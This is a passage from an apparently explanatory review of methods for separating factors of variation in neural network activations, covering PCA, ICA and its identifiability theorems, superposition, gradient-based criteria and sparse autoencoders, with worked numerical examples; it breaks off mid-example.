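# Separating the factors in a neural network's representation: methods applied after training compared with PCA, ICA and methods applied during training

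## The problem and the methods that address it

In machine learning, disentanglement means separating properties that a neural network has mixed together in its internal numbers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for the current input, called the layer's representation of the input, or activation vector. This list can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. For a photograph, it may encode the colour of an object and the angle of the light; for a sentence, the language and the topic. Properties like these, which vary across the data, are called factors of variation. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists terms for the same idea from other fields: "source" in signal separation, "latent variable" in probabilistic modelling, "feature" in neuroscience and interpretability, and "concept" in psychology.

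The classic statement of the goal is in *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), which distinguishes disentangling from invariance. An invariant representation discards a factor. For example, a face recogniser can be built to ignore lighting, but its builder has to know beforehand that lighting will never matter. A disentangled representation keeps both the face and the lighting, in separate places. Since the builder seldom knows which factors a later task will need, Bengio and colleagues recommended separating as many as possible and discarding as little as practical.

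Some single neurons (the individual entries of the list) already do this. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that many neurons in the early layers of the vision network InceptionV1 respond to curves and little else, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites that case and describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and an observer can infer rather little from knowing that one is active.

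### The linear model

Most of the methods start from the assumption that the network mixes factors by adding them up. Each factor has a direction in representation space and, for each input, a score: how red the object is, say. The activation is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its score. With the scores collected in a vector $z$ and the directions set side by side as the columns of a matrix $D$, this is

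$$e = Dz.$$

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, use this model to say exactly what success would be. A method should return a matrix $M$ such that

$$Me = PSz,$$

where $P$ only reorders the entries and $S$ only rescales them (a negative scale flips the sign). Each entry of $Me$ then follows one true factor and ignores the others. Order and scale have to stay free because the activations do not fix them: nothing marks one factor as the first, and doubling a score while halving its direction leaves $e$ as it was.

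Suppose a network is given pictures of an object in front of a wall, and the object and the wall can each be blue (score 0) or red (score 1). One of its layers has two neurons. The first computes the sum of the two scores, and the second computes the object's score minus the wall's.

| Picture | True scores $z$ (object, wall) | Activation $e$ | After separation, $Me$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue object, blue wall | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
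| Red object, blue wall | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Blue object, red wall | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Red object, red wall | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

The coordinates of $e$ are entangled. Repainting the wall changes both neurons, and the first neuron outputs 1 both for a red object on a blue wall and for a blue object on a red wall. Both colours can still be recovered, because half the sum of the two neurons is the object's colour and half their difference is the wall's. $M$ therefore has rows (½, ½) and (½, −½). Swapping those rows, or multiplying one by −3, would give an equally good answer. Leemann and colleagues show the same problem in networks trained on Shapes3D, a set of synthetic images of geometric bodies in a room. The networks' own coordinates mixed wall and floor colour, and a suitable $M$ separated them.

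The two directions in the example happen to be at right angles. If they were instead (1, 0) for the object and (0.6, 0.8) for the wall, projecting an activation onto the object's direction would give the object's score plus 0.6 times the wall's. Subtracting 0.75 times the second neuron from the first would give the object's score alone, so overlapping directions do not by themselves prevent separation. The direction that reads a factor can therefore differ from the direction along which the network writes it, and *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) keeps a separate matrix for each.

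The problem is hard because the true scores are unknown. For any invertible matrix $A$, the directions $DA$ with the scores $A^{-1}z$ produce exactly the same activations as $D$ with $z$. The activations alone therefore cannot determine the right directions and scores, so every method must also use external labels or an assumption about the factors.

Only the overall mapping from factors to activations is linear. The image can depend on the factors, and the activations on the image, in very complicated ways. Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with images of an elephant and a pink ball. Adding the images pixel by pixel gives a blur, but adding a vision network's representations of them gives approximately its representation of a single image showing both.

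### Enough dimensions, too few, or no single direction

When there are as many factors as dimensions and their directions are independent, $D$ is square and invertible, and $M = D^{-1}$ solves the problem exactly. Neurons can still be polysemantic, as in the table. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rotating two perfectly separate features by 45°. Each neuron then responds to both features, but their directions remain at right angles and the reverse rotation separates them again. In some layers, there is no reason to expect factors to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying a word embedding (the vector with which a language model represents a word) by a random invertible matrix, and undoing this in the next layer's weights, would give an identical model with completely different coordinates. An activation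 function applied neuron by neuron breaks that symmetry and makes factors more likely to align with neurons, though they often do not.

Neurons can also become polysemantic for other reasons. Random initial weights can place several features on one neuron, and, as Shi and colleagues recount, pressure towards sparse activity during training can then keep them there even when other neurons are available. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds correlations in the data and the redundancy that comes from dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Polysemanticity can also lower the prediction loss. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron in a language model and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. The average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training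 that minimises this loss therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even when no directions overlap.

Superposition occurs when there are more factors than dimensions. $D$ is then wider than it is tall, some directions must overlap, and no matrix $M$ can undo the mixing exactly for all scores. Recovery can still work if the factors are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which one neuron stores two on-off features as $e = z_1 - z_2$. A positive value means the first is present, a negative value means the second is, and this reading fails only when both are present and cancel. If each occurs independently in 5% of inputs, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately accounts for about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for at most half, however rare the features are.

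Trained networks, at least small ones, can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When the features were rarely present, it represented more than two, along overlapping directions.

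How much a layer can hold this way depends on how the features are read. According to results collected by Shi and colleagues, a single fixed linear map that must read every combination of $k$ active features needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as $k^2$, while a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation can work with a number roughly proportional to $k$. Neither requirement limits the total number of features very much. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that even with linear reading, this total can be exponential in the number of neurons. These results don't establish whether a given trained network stores features this way, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) rightly cautions against inferring it from polysemantic neurons alone.

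For some factors, $e = Dz$ is the wrong model, at least with one direction per factor. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the known examples. Language models place the days of the week around a circle; no single score can put Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday while keeping the other days in order. Some models lay out numbers along a spiral, and one type of recurrent network encodes positions in a sequence as concentric layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that every factor is a direction "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some factors well over a useful range.

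Information that a network represents linearly can also appear nonlinear if researchers choose the wrong factors to look for. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the network's activations, identified black and white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy. Probes that instead classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

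### What each method assumes and returns

Principal component analysis (PCA) assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie along orthogonal directions. It returns orthogonal directions ordered by how much of the data's variance lies along each.

Unlike PCA, independent component analysis (ICA) does not require the directions to be at right angles, but it assumes more about the scores. They must be statistically independent, and at most one may follow a Gaussian distribution. ICA centres the activations, rescales them so that every direction has the same variance (whitening), and then looks for the rotation whose scores are least Gaussian. It returns at most as many components as there are dimensions, so it cannot recover all the factors in superposition, though it may still find some of them.

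Sparse dictionary methods assume that each activation contains only a few factors from a large set. They learn a dictionary of directions, usually many more than there are dimensions. They also give each activation a code, which is the short list of weights used to reconstruct it from those directions. The most common version is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Bricken and colleagues fitted up to 131,072 directions to a layer of 512 neurons.

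To find a labelled concept direction, a person must name the factor and supply examples with and without it. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets and uses its weights as the direction, called a concept activation vector (CAV). The method assumes that the concept is linear and the labels are clean, and it returns one direction per named concept. In photographs of celebrities, the directions for "beard" and "necktie" were similar because the two often appear together in pictures of men.

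Training-time methods build the assumption into the network through its loss, its architecture or its data. Many add a penalty to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few random variables and reconstructs it from them. These methods produce a new network, ideally one in which each coordinate already follows a single factor, so that $M$ is not needed.

### Post-hoc is a matter of timing

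A post-hoc method is any method applied to a trained network without changing its weights. PCA and ICA are therefore post-hoc when run on a trained network's activations. Leemann and colleagues treat them that way, as do Erogullari and colleagues, who describe most post-hoc disentanglement as an extension of the two. Liu and Han applied ICA in this way to three language models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. One can ask whether newer post-hoc methods beat PCA and ICA, or whether any post-hoc method beats training the network differently. Asking whether post-hoc methods in general beat PCA and ICA is slightly confused, because PCA and ICA can themselves be post-hoc.

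The same mathematics can appear both in methods applied during training and in methods that are not. PCA works on raw data and needs no network, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a basic linear autoencoder learns essentially the same representation through training. Sparse autoencoders can also be confusing to classify, because fitting one involves a great deal of training. They count as post-hoc because the network under study does not change.

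### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof can establish that, under stated assumptions, the factors are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to order and scale. Whether a particular network meets those assumptions has to be tested empirically. Experiments with known factors, usually on synthetic images, allow a direct comparison of $Me$ with the true $z$. They are the cleanest test of recovery, but only for factors that the experimenter chose and could vary freely.

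The true $z$ is unknown for an ordinary trained network, so researchers use proxies. They measure how well the components reconstruct the activations, how well they predict a label, and whether people can interpret them. These proxies can mislead. Shi and colleagues cite sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely changed from their random initial values but which scored close to fully trained ones on several such measures.

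Lee and colleagues distinguish between the formation of a representation, meaning that the factor can be read from the activations, and its use, meaning that the network relies on it to produce its output. A probe gives evidence only about formation. Steering, an intervention that adds a direction to the activations or removes it, gives evidence about use. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents only that factor, since an edit along the "necktie" direction may also add a moustache.

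Researchers can also build a model whose factors are separable from the start and measure how much performance it loses. A small loss would show that a model of that size can have both separated factors and useful ability, but not that ordinarily trained models arrange their factors in the same way.

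## What PCA and ICA are proved to recover

PCA uses only two kinds of information: how much each neuron varies, and how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. After subtracting the mean from every activation, one collects these numbers in the covariance matrix $C = \mathbb{E}[ee^\top]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs. The scores along a unit direction $w$ have variance $w^\top C w$, and the first principal component is the direction that makes this variance largest. Setting the derivative to zero while holding the length of $w$ at one gives

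$$Cw = \lambda w,$$

so $w$ is an eigenvector of $C$ and $\lambda$ is the variance along it. The second component maximises the variance among directions at right angles to the first. It is an eigenvector too, and so are all the later ones. The scores along any two of them are uncorrelated, because $w_i^\top C w_j = \lambda_j w_i^\top w_j = 0$.

Whether these eigenvectors are the factors' own directions depends on $D$. If the factors are uncorrelated and $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of their variances, then $e = Dz$ implies $C = D\Lambda D^\top$. When the columns of $D$ are orthogonal unit vectors, this is an eigendecomposition of $C$, with the columns of $D$ as eigenvectors. Leemann and colleagues prove a related theorem about trained networks that encode uncorrelated factors along orthonormal directions. If the factors' variances are non-zero and unequal, then any orthonormal $M$ that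 makes the entries of $Me$ uncorrelated satisfies $Me = PSz$, with every scaling factor equal to 1 or −1. The variances have to be unequal because if two factors have the same variance, every direction in the plane they span is an eigenvector, so $C$ doesn't determine the factors' directions.

### A two-factor example

Take two independent factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let

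$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first neuron computes $2z_1 + z_2$ and the second computes $z_1 + 2z_2$. Since each factor has variance 1 and their covariance is zero,

$$C = DD^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, with variance 9, and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with variance 1. The scores are $3(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so PCA returns the sum and the difference of the factors, up to scale. The theorem does not apply because the columns of $D$ are not orthogonal.

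| Factors $(z_1, z_2)$ | Activation $e$ | PCA scores | Whitened | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (4.24, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, −1.41) | (0, −1.41) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | (−3, −3) | (−4.24, 0) | (−1.41, 0) | (−1, 1) |

The two PCA scores are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever the first is non-zero, the second is zero. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) uses the same diamond of four points to show the difference. Two variables are uncorrelated if the average of $y_1 y_2$ equals the product of their averages. To be independent, they must also meet this condition when $y_1$ and $y_2$ are replaced by any function of each, such as their squares. For points at (0, ±1) and (±1, 0), the average of $y_1^2 y_2^2$ is 0, but the product of the averages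 of $y_1^2$ and $y_2^2$ is ¼.

More data would not help PCA here, because an unknown $D$ in $n$ dimensions has $n^2$ entries and a covariance matrix contains only $n(n+1)/2$ distinct numbers. The difference, $n(n-1)/2$, is the number of parameters needed to specify a rotation. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presents ICA as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only up to second order (variances and covariances) and therefore finds orthogonal directions.

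### ICA step by step

ICA also starts by subtracting the mean. A simple way to do the next step, whitening, is to take the PCA scores, which are already uncorrelated, and divide each by its standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviations are 3 and 1, and the whitened coordinates are

$$x_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

After whitening, the remaining mixing must be a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The scale of the factors is arbitrary, so we can give each one variance 1 and write $x = \tilde{D}z$. Then $I = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = \tilde{D}\tilde{D}^\top$, so $\tilde{D}$ is orthogonal. Hyvärinen and Oja say that whitening solves half the problem, since an orthogonal matrix has about half as many free parameters as an arbitrary one.

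In two dimensions, only one angle, $\theta$, is left to find. Every candidate component $y = x_1\cos\theta + x_2\sin\theta$ has variance 1, so ICA uses the shape of the distribution to choose between them. Under mild conditions, a sum of many independent variables tends towards a Gaussian distribution (the central limit theorem), and even a sum of two is usually closer to Gaussian than either alone. A direction that mixes several factors should therefore have more Gaussian scores than a direction that isolates one, so ICA searches for directions with non-Gaussian scores.

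A common measure of this is excess kurtosis. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 it is

$$\mathrm{kurt}(y) = \mathbb{E}[y^4] - 3,$$

which is zero for a Gaussian. Each factor in the example has $y^4 = 1$ always, so its excess kurtosis is −2. The equal mixture $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ is 0 half the time and $\pm\sqrt{2}$ otherwise. Its average fourth power is 2, which makes its excess kurtosis −1. At a general angle the value is $-2 + \cos^2 2\theta$: −1 at 0°, −1.25 at 15°, −1.75 at 30° and −2 at 45°. Rotating by 45° gives $z_1$ and $-z_2$, as the last column of the table shows. The flipped sign is one of the ambiguities that no method can remove. Put together, the steps amount to a matrix $M$ with rows (⅔, −⅓) and (⅓, −⅔).

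The central limit theorem only motivates this search, since it concerns sums of very many variables. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, gives an exact argument. For independent factors with variance 1, and weights $w_j$ whose squares add up to 1,

$$\mathrm{kurt}\Big(\sum_j w_j z_j\Big) = \sum_j w_j^4\,\mathrm{kurt}(z_j).$$

The fourth powers of the weights add up to less than 1 unless all but one of the weights are zero. A mixture's excess kurtosis is therefore smaller in size than that of its most extreme factor, and the maximum is reached only by a single factor on its own. Mixing $k$ factors of the same kind in equal parts divides the excess kurtosis by $k$. An equal mixture of a hundred ±1 factors has an excess kurtosis of −0.02, which is hard to tell from a Gaussian's value of 0.

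### From kurtosis to FastICA

For a standardised score $y$, excess kurtosis equals the variance of $y^2$ minus 2. Its lowest possible value is therefore −2, which only a variable with two equally likely values reaches. Textbooks often describe excess kurtosis as the heaviness of a distribution's tails. That fits the standard cases, such as the uniform distribution (−1.2) and the Laplace distribution (3), which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, but Forré points out that it isn't a theorem. Consider a factor that is usually 0 and takes the values $a$ and $-a$ with probability $p$ each. Its excess kurtosis is $(1-6p)/(2p)$. At $p = 0.01$ this is 47, although the factor never exceeds $a$ and so has no tails in the usual sense. The excess kurtosis is zero at $p = 1/6$, as it is for a Gaussian, even though the factor takes only three values. If all the factors had $p = 1/6$, a search based on kurtosis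 could not distinguish between any two rotations.

Kurtosis also has a statistical weakness. Because it uses fourth powers, a handful of extreme activations can dominate the estimate. FastICA, the algorithm that Hyvärinen and Oja describe, can use a gentler function instead. It looks for the unit vector $w$ that maximises

$$J(w) = \big(\mathbb{E}[\log\cosh(w^\top x)] - \mathbb{E}[\log\cosh \nu]\big)^2,$$

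where $\nu$ is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The function $\log\cosh$ grows like a square near zero and like a straight line further out. A score ten standard deviations from the mean contributes about 9 to the average, compared with 10,000 for the fourth power. In the two-factor example, the average of $\log\cosh$ is about 0.434 for a single factor, 0.389 for the equal mixture and 0.375 for a Gaussian. $J$ is therefore roughly sixteen times larger at a factor than at the equal mixture.

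$J$ approximates negentropy, which is how much lower a variable's entropy is than that of a Gaussian with the same variance. A Gaussian has the largest entropy possible for its variance, so negentropy is zero for a Gaussian and positive for everything else, including the three-point case. Mutual information measures how much a set of components depend on one another, and it is zero only if they are independent. Hyvärinen and Oja show that, for uncorrelated components with variance 1, mutual information equals a constant minus the sum of the components' negentropies. Making such components as non-Gaussian as possible therefore makes them as independent as possible.

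To maximise $J$, FastICA starts from a random $w$ and repeats the update

$$w \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[x\tanh(w^\top x)] - \mathbb{E}[1 - \tanh^2(w^\top x)]\,w,$$

rescaling $w$ to length 1 each time, until the direction stops changing. This is an approximate Newton method, so it needs no step size and converges quickly when the ICA model holds. To find further components, the algorithm removes from each new $w$ its projections onto the directions already found, so that it can't converge to the same answer twice. A symmetric version updates all the directions together and makes them orthogonal after every step.

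### Comon's theorem

Independent components would be of little use if several different sets of them could explain the same activations. Comon ruled this out using a result that Darmois and Skitovich had published separately in 1953. Their theorem is that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every non-constant variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018) proves and explains it.

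With two factors the argument is short. After whitening, and apart from a possible reflection, the outputs of any candidate solution are

$$y_1 = z_1\cos\varphi - z_2\sin\varphi, \qquad y_2 = z_1\sin\varphi + z_2\cos\varphi.$$

Unless $\varphi$ is a multiple of 90°, both factors appear in both outputs, and the outputs can be independent only if both factors are Gaussian. So if the outputs are independent and at most one factor is Gaussian, $\varphi$ is a multiple of 90°, and the outputs are the factors themselves, perhaps swapped or with a sign reversed. With more factors, any orthogonal matrix that still mixes them has at least two columns with two or more non-zero entries, so by the same reasoning, independent outputs require at least two Gaussian factors. Pavan and Miranda note that, under these conditions, making each pair of outputs independent makes the whole set independent.

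Leemann and colleagues apply this to trained networks. Suppose the factors are independent, none is constant, at most one is Gaussian, and $D$ has full rank. Then any $M$ that makes the entries of $Me$ mutually independent satisfies $Me = PSz$. The directions may overlap at any angle and the variances may be equal, so the theorem covers the example where PCA failed. The network can be trained in any way, for example as a classifier or an autoencoder, as long as the overall map from factors to activations is linear. However, the theorem assumes the exact distribution of the activations, while FastICA uses a finite sample and an approximate objective, so it returns an estimate.

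### Correlated factors

PCA and ICA both return uncorrelated components by construction. If the true factors are correlated, neither method can return them all, however much data there is. Leemann and colleagues describe a pretrained image classifier that misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern, because most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. Explaining that error requires separate components for darkness and the lantern, which are correlated in the data.

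The two-factor example also shows what goes wrong when the factors are correlated. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ agree in 75% of inputs, which gives them a correlation of 0.5, and the network already keeps each on its own neuron, so that $D$ is the identity. PCA returns their sum and difference, with variances 1.5 and 0.5. ICA does slightly better, because a search by kurtosis can find $z_1$, which is two-valued and so still has the lowest possible kurtosis, −2. But the next component has to be uncorrelated with $z_1$, and the only candidate left is $(z_1 - 2z_2)/\sqrt{3}$, which mixes the two factors even though the network had kept them separate.

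Correlated factors can themselves be mixtures of independent ones. If height and weight were both weighted sums of an independent "size" and "build", ICA would correctly recover size and build, even if the user wanted height and weight. ICA is proved to recover the independent factors behind the activations, and these need not be the properties that people have names for. In other cases there is at least a warning sign, because outputs that are still clearly dependent after the best rotation show that the activations did not come from a linear mixture of that many independent factors.

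Identifying $D$ does not require full independence. In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) prove that pairwise mean independence is enough for sufficiently general distributions. Under this condition, knowing one score does not change the average of another but may change its spread. Two factors can satisfy it if their strengths rise and fall together but their signs are unrelated. They also prove that dropping the condition for even one pair generally makes $D$ unidentifiable. In their simulations, enforcing full independence could make the estimates worse when only the weaker condition held.

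Mean independence is a weaker requirement than full independence, but mean-independent factors are still uncorrelated, so the result doesn't cover correlated factors such as darkness and jack-o'-lanterns. The "sufficiently general" condition also excludes some simple cases. In the original ±1 example, the sum and difference of the factors are mean independent too, so mean independence can't distinguish them from the factors, although full independence can.

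### Gaussian factors

ICA can't separate two independent Gaussian factors. If both have variance 1, their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so it stays the same after any rotation, and the rotated scores are also independent. Excess kurtosis and negentropy are zero in every direction, so the problem affects every ICA algorithm. ICA can still handle one Gaussian factor, because the other factors determine every direction except its own. PCA can separate several Gaussian factors if the network encodes them orthogonally and with unequal variances. With the same encoding, PCA's guarantee also holds for non-Gaussian factors that are uncorrelated but not independent, while ICA's doesn't.

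This case matters in practice because, as Leemann and colleagues note, popular generative models often use a Gaussian embedding space. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, cite a classical result that the directions of the non-Gaussian factors are still unique, however many Gaussian factors there are, as long as no two directions coincide. Forré proves that the factors also remain identifiable when Gaussian noise is added to the activations, provided that the factors' directions are linearly independent and no factor contains a Gaussian part that could be split off.

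### More factors than dimensions

When a layer stores more factors than it has dimensions, the data can determine the factors' directions even if one cannot read their scores. In the square case, where the two numbers are equal, these go together. Wang and Seigal show that if no factor is Gaussian, the directions are identifiable exactly when no two of them lie along the same line. If one factor is Gaussian, typical directions in $n$ dimensions are identifiable for up to $n(n-1)/2$ factors, but not for more than $n(n-1)/2 + 1$. For a layer of 512 neurons, $n(n-1)/2$ is 130,816.

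Three factors in two dimensions are too many for ICA to determine their directions if one factor is Gaussian. Wang and Seigal give an example with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the factor along (1, 1) is Gaussian. They then replace (1, 1) with (1, 2) and construct different independent factors that produce exactly the same distribution of activations.

Reading the scores is harder. With the same three directions, the scores (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both produce the activation (1, 1), so no linear map can distinguish them, even if the directions are known perfectly. Ordinary ICA is not designed for either task because it fits a square matrix, with as many components as dimensions. When there are more factors than components, the theorem that Leemann and colleagues take from Comon does not guarantee what the components represent.

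### Using the pixels when factors are dependent

The statistics of the scores cannot separate correlated factors, so Leemann and colleagues instead use how each factor changes the image. Let $g$ be the process that turns factors into an image. Its Jacobian $J_g$ has one column per factor, and each column lists how much every pixel changes when that factor changes slightly. Wall colour and floor colour may be strongly correlated across a dataset, but their columns are non-zero at different pixels.

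The first criterion, disjoint mechanisms, requires that no pixel depend on more than one factor. The pixels that each factor affects may vary from image to image, so a bird's head and wings can move around the picture. The second criterion, independent mechanisms, is looser and requires only that the columns of $J_g$ be orthogonal. For example, brightening a bar and moving it up both change the pixels along its top and bottom edges. Brightening raises the values at both edges, while moving raises them at one and lowers them at the other. For a symmetrical bar, the products of these changes cancel when summed, so the two columns are orthogonal.

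A researcher normally has the trained encoder $f$ but not $g$. To connect the two, Leemann and colleagues assume that the encoder is faithful. This means that all the factors are linearly recoverable from its activations, so that $f(g(z)) = Dz$ with $D$ invertible. The encoder must also be "lazy", meaning that its activations do not respond to pixel changes that no factor could cause. They prove that if $M$ undoes $D$ for such an encoder, each row of $MJ_f$, which is the gradient of one recovered score with respect to the pixels, is a rescaled column of $J_g$. A researcher can therefore search for an $M$ that makes these gradients disjoint, or orthogonal, without knowing $g$.

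Disjointness alone is enough to separate the factors. If $M$ still mixed two factors in one row, another row would have to contain at least one of them, because $M$ is invertible, and the gradients of the two rows would overlap on that factor's pixels. In the ideal case, a single image is enough. One picks as many pixels as there are factors, such that the corresponding columns of $J_f$ are linearly independent, and inverts the matrix formed by those columns. Real gradients are noisy, so Leemann and colleagues instead minimise the overlap over many images.

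Orthogonality alone does not determine the factors. For example, dividing the sky into "left sky" and "right sky" gives two factors with orthogonal gradients, but so does dividing it into "upper sky" and "lower sky", which are different mixtures of the same pixels. To exclude such cases, the theorem for independent mechanisms adds a condition of unequal magnitude ratios, which requires two images between which the gradients of different factors grow or shrink by different proportions. The mathematics is close to PCA's. The first image is used to whiten the gradients, and an eigendecomposition on the second determines the remaining rotation. This step requires unequal ratios, just as PCA requires unequal variances. On two artificial datasets, one built for each criterion, the matching criterion recovered the factors perfectly and the other failed, consistent with the theorems.

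Neither theorem restricts the distribution of the factors, so they may be Gaussian, correlated or both. The theorems instead rely on assumptions about images and encoders that Leemann and colleagues concede do not hold strictly in most practical settings. Disjointness suits scenes made of separate parts, but it fails for lighting, which changes nearly every pixel, and for an object's colour and shape, which change the same pixels. Orthogonality allows some overlap, and the requirement of unequal ratios seems fairly mild when the sizes and positions of objects vary.

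The faithful encoder is probably the most doubtful assumption. A classifier trained to disregard lighting has no lighting score to recover, and one that reacts to sensor noise is not lazy. To support laziness, Leemann and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradients highlighted the relevant parts of an image, but those gradients were noisy, so laziness holds at best approximately. They would still choose disjoint mechanisms for images and use ICA only when there is some evidence that the factors are independent. They consider the orthogonal encoding that PCA needs "rather unlikely in practice". They also suggest that independent mechanisms may apply beyond images, but extending them to text is not straightforward, because words are discrete and a sentence has no derivative with respect to its topic.

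## Sparse dictionaries: when the answer is unique and whether repeated runs agree

Learning a sparse dictionary is a special case of ICA when there are as many factors as dimensions and no noise. Olshausen (1996) made this connection in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* by treating sparse coding as maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the directions that make the observed data most probable.

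Suppose the factors are independent and each follows a Laplace distribution, with density $\tfrac12 e^{-|z|}$. If $D$ is square and invertible, and $M = D^{-1}$ has rows $m_i$, each activation has exactly one code, $z = Me$. The average log-likelihood is then

$$\log|\det M| - \sum_i \mathbb{E}|m_i^\top e| + \text{constant}.$$

The first term keeps $M$ from shrinking to zero. When the activations are whitened and $M$ is a rotation, that term is zero, so the task is to find the rotation whose scores have the smallest average absolute value. FastICA's $\log\cosh$ is a smoothed version of the absolute value.

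Sparse coding is a form of ICA that assumes the factors are sparse, so it can fail when they are not. In the earlier two-factor example, the average absolute value is 1 for each factor but only 0.71 for the equal mixture. A search for sparse scores would therefore return the factors' sum and difference, the same wrong answer as PCA, while FastICA finds the factors.

Natural images seem to suit both sparse coding and ICA. Olshausen's sparse coding algorithm learned small, oriented, wavelet-like patterns from them. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The “Independent Components” of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, ran ICA on natural scenes and obtained edge detectors.

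The equivalence ends when there are more directions than dimensions, the case that Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, took up as a possible model of the visual cortex. The attraction of extra directions, according to *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, is that they can specialise in a larger variety of features. But because $D$ then has no inverse, the method has to infer a code for each input, usually by solving

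$$\min_z \; \|e - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of using large or numerous weights. Decoding is still linear, but the code is now a nonlinear function of the activation.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Solving that problem separately for billions of activations is slow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a single pass through a small encoder, followed by a linear decoder:

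$$\hat z = \sigma\big(W(e - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat e = \hat D\hat z + b.$$

Here $W$, $\hat D$, $b$ and $c$ are learned, and $\sigma$ makes the code sparse. Each column of $\hat D$, together with its entry in $\hat z$, is one component, which SAE researchers call a latent or a feature.

In the original version, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the loss is

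$$\|e - \hat e\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i \hat z_i.$$

The second term is called an L1 penalty. Training could lower it without changing the reconstruction by making the code ten times smaller and the directions ten times longer, so the directions are fixed at length 1. The penalty also makes the active entries too small. If one factor is present with strength $s$, the loss $(s - \hat z)^2 + \lambda\hat z$ is lowest at $\hat z = s - \lambda/2$.

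A TopK SAE replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so every input gets the same number of components, however complicated it is. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes two more flexible versions. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each component. Another variant, AbsTopK, keeps the entries largest in absolute value and so allows negative weights. Without negative weights, a factor that can be positive or negative needs two opposite directions.

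*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes several older methods as the same reconstruction problem under different restrictions. PCA requires orthogonal directions. K-means clustering allows one active entry per input, with weight 1. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires both the directions and the weights to be non-negative, so it works only on non-negative activations. Semi-NMF drops the restriction on the directions, and convex NMF makes each direction a weighted average of data points. A ReLU SAE is close to semi-NMF, but it adds a sparsity penalty and computes the weights with a one-pass encoder.

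### Three directions in a plane

Take three unit directions at 120° to one another:

$$d_1 = (0, 1), \quad d_2 = (\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, -\tfrac12), \quad d_3 = (-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, -\tfrac12).$$

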